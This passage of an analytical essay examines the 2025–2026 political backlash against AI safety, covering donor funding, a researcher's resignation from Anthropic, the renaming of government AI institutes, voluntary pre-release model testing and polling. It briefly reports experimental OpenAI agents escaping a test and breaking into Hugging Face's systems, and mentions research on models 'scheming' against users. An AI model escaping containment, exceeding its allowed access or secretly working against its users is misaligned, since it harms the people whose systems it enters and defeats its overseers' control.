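In November Sacks instead blamed philanthropists, saying that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had used $1 billion from effective altruist billionaires to turn Americans against AI. The figure came from Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who had mapped hundreds of organisations concerned with existential risk and traced much of their money to a few donors, including Moskovitz, Bankman-Fried and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that she concluded this was a "top down" movement. Open Philanthropy answered that it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" and that leaders of both parties shared its concerns.

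Weiss-Blatt's claim about the concentration of funding is broadly right, and Open Philanthropy did not deny being a large donor. Sacks's claim that the money changed public opinion is much weaker. He cited polling in which 83 per cent of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39 per cent in the United States. But the polling firm Ipsos had found almost the same gap in a survey published in January 2022, with 78 per cent in China and 35 per cent in the United States. That was before ChatGPT existed and most Americans had heard of AI doom. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Fortune that most people worry about cheating, bias and jobs, which are not the donors' main concerns.

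The dispute became much more public in the summer of 2026. On 21 July OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed that experimental OpenAI agents had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face's systems. A week later about 1,300 employees of the leading American AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the government to slow down the automation of AI development.

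On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic. In seven posts on X, he wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, where he had worked before, was acting responsibly and that they were "gambling with our lives". He thought people at Anthropic understood the danger but had convinced themselves that they must win the race because nobody else would be careful. He hoped for agreements between American companies and suggested that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

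Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was more than 10 per cent. Hubinger also said the company had no plan yet for controlling superintelligence (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). According to paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, Dario Amodei agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him" and called for a slower pace in his own essay.

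The administration rejected the warnings within a week. On 14 September Trump told the head of the chipmaker Nvidia that "the whole thing is a hoax". A Defense Department account posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Emil Michael, the department's head of research, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. On 18 September Sacks (2026) warned in *This is Trust & Safety 2.0* of a plan to put "unfireable EA minders" inside every AI company. A White House memo accused effective altruists of preferring "shrimp over families", a reference to their interest in animal welfare.

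Officials' policy argument was that slowing AI development would let China take the lead. People who think the risk of extinction is small can reasonably find that persuasive. The slogan adds nothing to that argument. It portrays concern about AI as foreign to America by tying it to a movement that many people who share that concern have never joined.

### Who spread the attacks

For *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (2026), Tyler Johnston used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts from X and identify dozens of accounts promoting the backlash. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, which included calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", tying AI safety to the "woke left", and criticising METR. All nine had been around for some time, but each rose sharply just after Coxon resigned.

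Johnston found that many of the most active accounts had links to the White House, the AI industry or political groups working for it. They included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Leading the Future, an industry advocacy group. Their messages reached officials, and the White House reposted the Pentagon's slogan. But some of the heaviest posters had no known ties to the industry, and a few on the left dismissed fears about AI as company hype.

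This is good evidence that people with a financial interest helped to spread the attacks. It cannot show what share of the criticism they produced, because Johnston searched for certain phrases and then studied the accounts that used them most. If 50 of 1,000 critics of AI safety had industry ties, and 40 of those 50 posted constantly, a study of the 60 most active accounts could find that two thirds were linked to the industry, although only 5 per cent of all critics were. The most active accounts may still matter most, since more people read them.

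One would also expect a sudden rise in posts after a thread with 173 million views, even without any coordination. One of Johnston's nine categories is the argument that existing liability law makes new regulation unnecessary. That is an ordinary policy position, and counting it with the "doomer cult" posts makes the backlash look larger and less reasonable than it was.

Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, a watchdog group that campaigns on the conduct of AI companies, is not neutral. He believes the backlash is an attempt to prevent regulation, but he acknowledges that well-funded groups are also promoting fears about AI and that they deserve scepticism.

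### Was the alarm a campaign?

Critics of AI safety have done similar research on its supporters. *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026), published in the conservative Stanford Review, alleges a "premeditated effort" to use the Hugging Face break-in, the open letter and Coxon's resignation to win support for a slowdown. The article notes that two non-profit groups, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the letter, and it traces their leaders' jobs and donations to effective altruism. It also reports that Anthropic had given money to a Democrat and a Republican who introduced AI bills two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in.

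Some of these links are solid. Page Hedley, one of Guidelight's leaders, spoke at an effective altruism conference in 2016 and was a director at Longview Philanthropy, which had received $17.9 million from the FTX Future Fund. Readers who wanted to know who organised the letter have a right to that history. But Hedley joined Longview in 2024, more than a year after FTX collapsed, so the link is that Hedley worked for an organisation Bankman-Fried had once funded. Steven Adler, Guidelight's other leader, had worked at the Roots of Progress Institute, which promotes technological progress and is unlikely to attract opponents of technology.

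The letter named the two groups that had helped with it, so their involvement was not secret. People who share a goal often plan together, and an open letter with 1,300 signatures needs an organiser. To show that the alarm was manufactured, Wang would need evidence that the organisers invented or exaggerated the danger, or that the signatories did not mean what they signed. The break-in did happen, and OpenAI disclosed it.

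Goertzel describes Coxon as a long-standing believer in AI doom who joined the industry and timed his departure for maximum effect. Goertzel's evidence includes a 2021 fellowship at a London "college of political technology" and a $20,159 scholarship in 2022 from Moskovitz's foundation, although he concedes that the exact sum is "online gossip". Pirate Wires (2026), a technology publication, reported that a public relations firm with many AI safety clients had booked Coxon's interviews, though Coxon had said he was not working with any outside organisation. One of its unnamed sources said the firm had also booked interviews for Nate Soares, another prominent advocate, to coincide with Coxon's announcement.

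If those sources are right, Coxon misled the public about who was helping him. Booking records or the firm's own account could settle this. An earlier scholarship would also correct the popular story of a programmer who became frightened by what he saw at work. Neither finding would show that he was faking his fears. Goertzel thinks the whole affair was a media operation but still calls those fears heartfelt, and by most accounts Coxon left two months before he would have received his Anthropic shares.

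## What the attacks on AI safety have changed so far

The fiercest attacks on AI safety came in September 2026, too recently for many people to have changed careers or finished different research in response. But American officials had been disparaging the field since early 2025, when Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". Governments and donors have had nearly two years to respond to this earlier criticism.

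### Two institutes drop the word "safety"

Britain and the United States both founded AI safety institutes in 2023 to test advanced models. On 14 February 2025, days after the Paris AI summit, Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the British institute the AI Security Institute. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the new name reflected a focus on serious dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute gained a criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office. The government said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

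Kyle insisted that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had concentrated on security from the start. If Hogarth was right, dropping the focus on bias changed little at the institute, and the announcement was mostly boundary work that separated tests for dangerous capabilities from the more politically divisive study of algorithmic discrimination. But some outsiders worried that the government was turning away from safety and towards national security, as The Independent reported in *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*.

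Kyle (2025) gave fuller reasons ten days later in a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee. He wrote that other programmes in his department were dealing with bias, and warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. So the government still recognised AI safety researchers' most disputed worry after the name change, at least on paper. Neither document mentions American criticism of AI safety, and the timing alone is weak evidence that Vance's speech had any influence.

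The American renaming was openly political. On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and told the centre to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cyber-attacks and biological and chemical weapons. He also told it to assess foreign AI systems and "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other governments.

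Observers disagreed about how much had changed. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". In *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics*, Carvao (2025) saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and competition.

The centre's record supports MacKenzie's side of the argument about testing. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. NIST, the standards agency that houses the centre, does not say how many were completed before the renaming. Developers often supplied versions with weakened safeguards so that testers could assess capabilities that the safeguards might otherwise hide. The centre's head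 of safety was Paul Christiano, whose Alignment Research Center had started METR as a project, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*.

Carvao's case is stronger when it concerns purpose, because a testing body that also campaigns against foreign regulation has a second purpose. The phrase "demonstrable risks" also leaves little room for dangers that no existing model has shown, which are the ones many AI safety researchers worry about most. Penrose renamed his laboratory after its work had changed, whereas these two governments renamed institutes whose main work continued.

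### Washington brings back reviews of new models

On the first day of his second term, President Trump revoked President Biden's order requiring AI companies to test new models for safety and share the results with the government before release. His officials revived the idea in the spring of 2026 because of Mythos, a model that Anthropic had made available to about 50 companies. Mythos was so good at finding ways to break into software that the government considered it a national security risk.

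Platformer's May 2026 column *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* describes the confusion that followed. The White House opposed Anthropic's plan to let about 70 more companies use Mythos, while the National Security Agency was using it to search for weaknesses in Microsoft's products. The administration had tried to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" because the company would not let the Pentagon put its models to "all lawful use", and it was defending that attempt in court. Some officials were phasing out Anthropic's models while others were trying to give more agencies access to them.

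On 5 May CAISI announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change of approach. An executive order followed on 2 June, after the White House abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in May. It asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before releasing them. According to Tech Policy Press' *Trump signs previously shelved AI executive order*, some officials had compared the plan to an "FDA for AI". But the order rules out compulsory licences. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) credits David Sacks, who had by then left his White House job, with keeping the reviews short and voluntary.

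The columnist at Platformer, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, wrote in May that the industry now faced rules "awfully similar" to Biden's. The final framework looks weaker. It covers only closed models, which companies run on their own computers, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Anyone can download an open model, and its developer cannot recall it, so testing before release matters at least as much for these models. Kyle had told the British institute to test both kinds. Sources also told Axios that the framework does not clearly define a national security risk. Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reported that the White House showed the text to selected companies but not to the public. The White House had still not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*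 (2026).

By November CAISI had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to the Associated Press story *AP sources* (PBS News, 2026), staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) adds that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Conservative critics had asked who would control the evaluators inside AI companies. The same question now applies to the government's evaluators, whose unpublished findings outsiders cannot check.

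Officials evidently did not need to respect AI safety as a field to act on one of its warnings. They arranged to test models in May and June, then ridiculed people worried about AI in September. They acted because they could see one model's abilities for themselves, and they responded mainly to the danger it had made obvious, which was hacking. Their dislike of AI safety may have helped keep the reviews voluntary and secret, but so may lobbying by companies or the fear of losing to China. The order alone does not establish which mattered most.

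### More money, mostly from the same donors

Private donors have kept funding AI safety despite the attacks. The *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), a mid-year digest for people seeking grants, estimates what the main funders gave in 2025 and will give in 2026.

| Funder | 2025 ($ million) | Expected in 2026 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 |
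| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 30 |
| Four smaller funders | 16 | 50 |
| Total | 541 | 1,780 |

The totals leave out two small funds for which the bulletin has only one figure. These totals imply that giving will more than triple, and that Coefficient Giving's share will fall from 74 to 56 per cent even though its grants will more than double.

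These are rough numbers. The bulletin's 2025 figure for Coefficient Giving counts only grants made public, so some of the apparent growth may come from differences in counting. The estimate for Longview is double the amount it moved in the first half of 2026. Some money may be counted twice, because funders sometimes give through one another. Transformer, which gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving, counted only $205 million from that source since January 2024, about half of what the bulletin lists for 2025 alone. But even if the 2026 total were half the estimate, giving would still have risen by nearly two thirds.

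AI safety has been this resilient partly because it had little public money to lose. Federal agencies have shown limited interest in research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Congress was able to nearly end firearm research by frightening one agency, but it has no comparable power over private donors such as Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, who finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

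However, the field has not yet attracted many new large donors. The *AI safety funder bulletin* notes that, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the biggest funders have all been involved for a long time. Rich people may be avoiding a cause associated with effective altruism. They may also be slow, since a donor who first took an interest in AI in 2025 might need several years to hire staff and choose what to fund.

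One donor's dominance already affects how organisations plan. Lewars (2026), in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, recalls strategy meetings at which people asked, "what will Coefficient Giving think of that?" He argues that the number of funders matters less than whether another could take over if the largest stopped funding. He thinks none could for many of Coefficient Giving's grantees. Lewars advises wealthy donors for a living and says readers should discount his views accordingly, but the bulletin's figures support him. In 2025, all the other funders in the table together gave about a third as much as Coefficient Giving.

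FTX's collapse had already shown how a scandal at a funder can harm the field. One person in the field later recalled that people left well-paid jobs to start AI safety organisations when Bankman-Fried's money was available. When that money disappeared a few months later, more people were competing for about as much funding as there had been before he offered it. Lewars points out that FTX's foundation provided a fairly small part of the movement's funding, so a scandal at Coefficient Giving would do far more harm.

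The growth in Anthropic's value could reduce this dependence on one donor, but it would increase dependence on one industry. Before the company sold shares to the public, Lewars estimated that AI fortunes could bring charities more than $37 billion. That is over twenty times what the bulletin expects AI safety to receive in 2026, though much of it would go to other causes, such as global health and farm animals. Lewars wants the new donors to set up several large foundations instead of giving their money to the existing one. He concedes that with independent funders, a harmful project that most of them reject could still go ahead if one supports it. His plan would protect grantees from a scandal at any single foundation, but not from a fall in the price of AI shares or from public anger at AI companies.

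### Who is joining

The field has also kept growing. About 1,100 people worked full time at AI safety organisations in September 2025, according to a rough count, with 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, advocacy and similar work. The equivalent estimate for 2022 was 400. The true number is probably higher because the count missed many academics and Chinese groups, though it included some people at broader institutes who spend little time on AI safety.

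People kept entering the field after FTX collapsed near the start of this period. But OpenAI released ChatGPT in the same month, and the excitement that followed drew people into every kind of work on AI. If the scandal turned some recruits away, this influx could easily have hidden the loss.

MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced mentors, received roughly 20 times as many applications as it had three years earlier, and Transformer reports that getting in is now almost as hard as getting into Harvard. Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of language models, told Transformer that academics used to be as suspicious of people worried about AI wiping out humanity as they would be of "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". She now calls safety a "super, super hot topic" among students. Finding out whether the field's reputation still holds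 recruitment back would require comparing MATS with AI programmes unrelated to safety, where applications may have grown even faster.

None of these figures shows whether the effective altruism label attracts people or puts them off. A training programme could test this by randomly sending each student one of two advertisements that differed only in whether they mentioned effective altruism, then comparing who applied. It would need to compare applicants' politics and academic backgrounds as well as their numbers, because a label that put off conservatives and attracted an equal number of progressives would leave the total unchanged. The counts also predate the attacks of September 2026, which may have frightened some people away and persuaded others that the work was urgent.

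### A separate system of training and publishing

AI safety researchers had cut themselves off from much of academic science before the government attacked them. Transformer attributes this partly to cost and speed. Training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips, more than any university could afford. A doctorate can take six years, and even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper. People who expect AI to overtake human abilities within two years have little patience for these delays.

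The AI safety field built its own institutions. A newcomer can train at MATS, get a grant from a donor linked to effective altruism, and publish on LessWrong, an online forum popular with people who worry about AI. The AI Alignment Forum is more selective. It admits people who have earned "significant trust" from existing members, and working professionally on alignment is not enough. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked researchers outside universities why they did not publish in the usual places. A common answer was, "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me."

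AI safety researchers can get training, money and praise without impressing anyone outside their field. This is nearly the opposite of behavioural genetics, which Panofsky called an "inside out" field, where researchers looked to other disciplines for recognition.

Transformer argues that the isolation harms the research. Its main example is mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how computations inside a model produce its behaviour. Language-processing researchers complain that newcomers to the subject ignore their literature and "reinvent" existing methods. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, blames the subject's popularity on Anthropic's leaders and the grantmakers close to them. Another group of scientists fears that studies of "scheming", in which a model secretly works against its users, are repeating the mistakes of researchers who tried fifty years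 ago to teach apes language. They say that most of the papers come from a small, close-knit group and have overlapping authors, and that people who already fear rogue AI may be too quick to see it in ambiguous results.

These are mostly opinions from interviews and essays. Better evidence would be a count of how often AI safety papers and mainstream papers on the same problem cite each other. Ordinary peer review is a poor standard of comparison, because researchers throughout machine learning post papers online without waiting for it, and some overworked reviewers use ChatGPT to do their reviews. The separation may also be shrinking as more computer science departments take up safety.

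Isolation matters more once a field is under attack. A biologist accused of serving a political movement can point to a university department, a learned society and journals that rivals also read. Many AI safety researchers can point only to organisations that share the same few donors and often employ one another's friends, which looks to a suspicious outsider like confirmation of the charge. Cryonicists, like AI safety researchers, neglected the established scientists closest to them, though AI safety has far more allies in universities than cryonics ever had.

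### What researchers write and leave out

Governments changed their vocabulary from "safety" to "security" and "standards", and some donors also prefer other words. The OpenAI Foundation calls its programme "AI resilience", although it includes the safety of models. But a funder's label is weak evidence about what its grantees do, and "resilience" is a reasonable name for a programme that also covers defences against hackers and diseases. The American centre's latest name also includes "super intelligence", a term that Bostrom's book did much to popularise, so the changes in vocabulary have not all gone in one direction.

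One could test whether researchers have changed their own wording by comparing groups that depend on government contracts with groups that do not, as Rohner and colleagues did with economists. If the groups that depend on contracts began using the word "safety" less often but kept running the same experiments, the change would be cosmetic. It would be more serious if researchers kept testing whether models can help hackers but stopped studying whether models deceive their developers, because officials are more willing to fund the hacking tests.

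The clearest sign of self-censorship so far comes from inside OpenAI. A former employee told Transformer that an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff searched research papers for anything unflattering. Most of their comments concerned how a paper would look, not whether it was right. Researchers who expected trouble wondered why they should start a project at all. Transformer also quotes a former OpenAI researcher who said it was much easier to publish claims about AI's benefits than about its dangers.

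Transformer does not name either source, and a bitter former employee might exaggerate. But some of the HIV researchers Kempner surveyed behaved in much the same way. The pressure on the AI researchers had a different cause, though. They feared embarrassing their employer, and the clampdown on publishing began around 2022, when AI companies were starting to sell products and well before the Trump administration took an interest. If a study found AI safety researchers avoiding certain topics in 2026, it would have to separate commercial caution from political caution.

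### Public concern during the attacks

The September campaign did not visibly make Americans less worried about AI, if that was its aim. Forlini cites a Politico poll from that month in which 63 per cent of Americans said AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity, and writes that hostility to AI seemed to have grown since the attacks began. According to Johnston, the polling firm Blue Rose Research found that the importance people attached to AI rose more in one week than in the previous year.

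The two polls measure different things. The Blue Rose result is evidence of attention, not agreement, because someone can think about AI more often without becoming more afraid of it. The 63 per cent figure does concern fear, but one poll cannot show a rise unless the same firm asked the same question earlier. "At least a moderate risk" is also a broad category that could include both people who worry about extinction at night and people who picked the middle option and gave it no further thought.

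Even a well-measured rise in concern would be hard to attribute to the attacks. Officials began their campaign within a week of Coxon's resignation. In the same period, Dario Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk all said the industry needed ways to control the pace of development, and newspapers and broadcasters covered the dangers for weeks. The attacks may have backfired by giving the warnings more publicity. Or they may have reassured some people while the warnings alarmed more people, in which case concern would have risen further without the attacks. A survey could separate these effects by showing everyone a warning like Coxon's, adding the slogan about effective altruism for a random half, and asking everyone how worried they were.

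National averages can also hide the outcome Yudkowsky feared most, a split between the parties. Suppose that 60 per cent of both Democrats and Republicans are worried about AI, and that after a month of attacks the figure rises to 76 per cent among Democrats and falls to 54 per cent among Republicans. The parties would now be 22 points apart, and a Republican senator who wanted to regulate AI would find it harder to vote for a bill. Yet if the two groups are the same size, overall concern would have risen from 60 to 65 per cent, and journalists would report that the attacks had failed.
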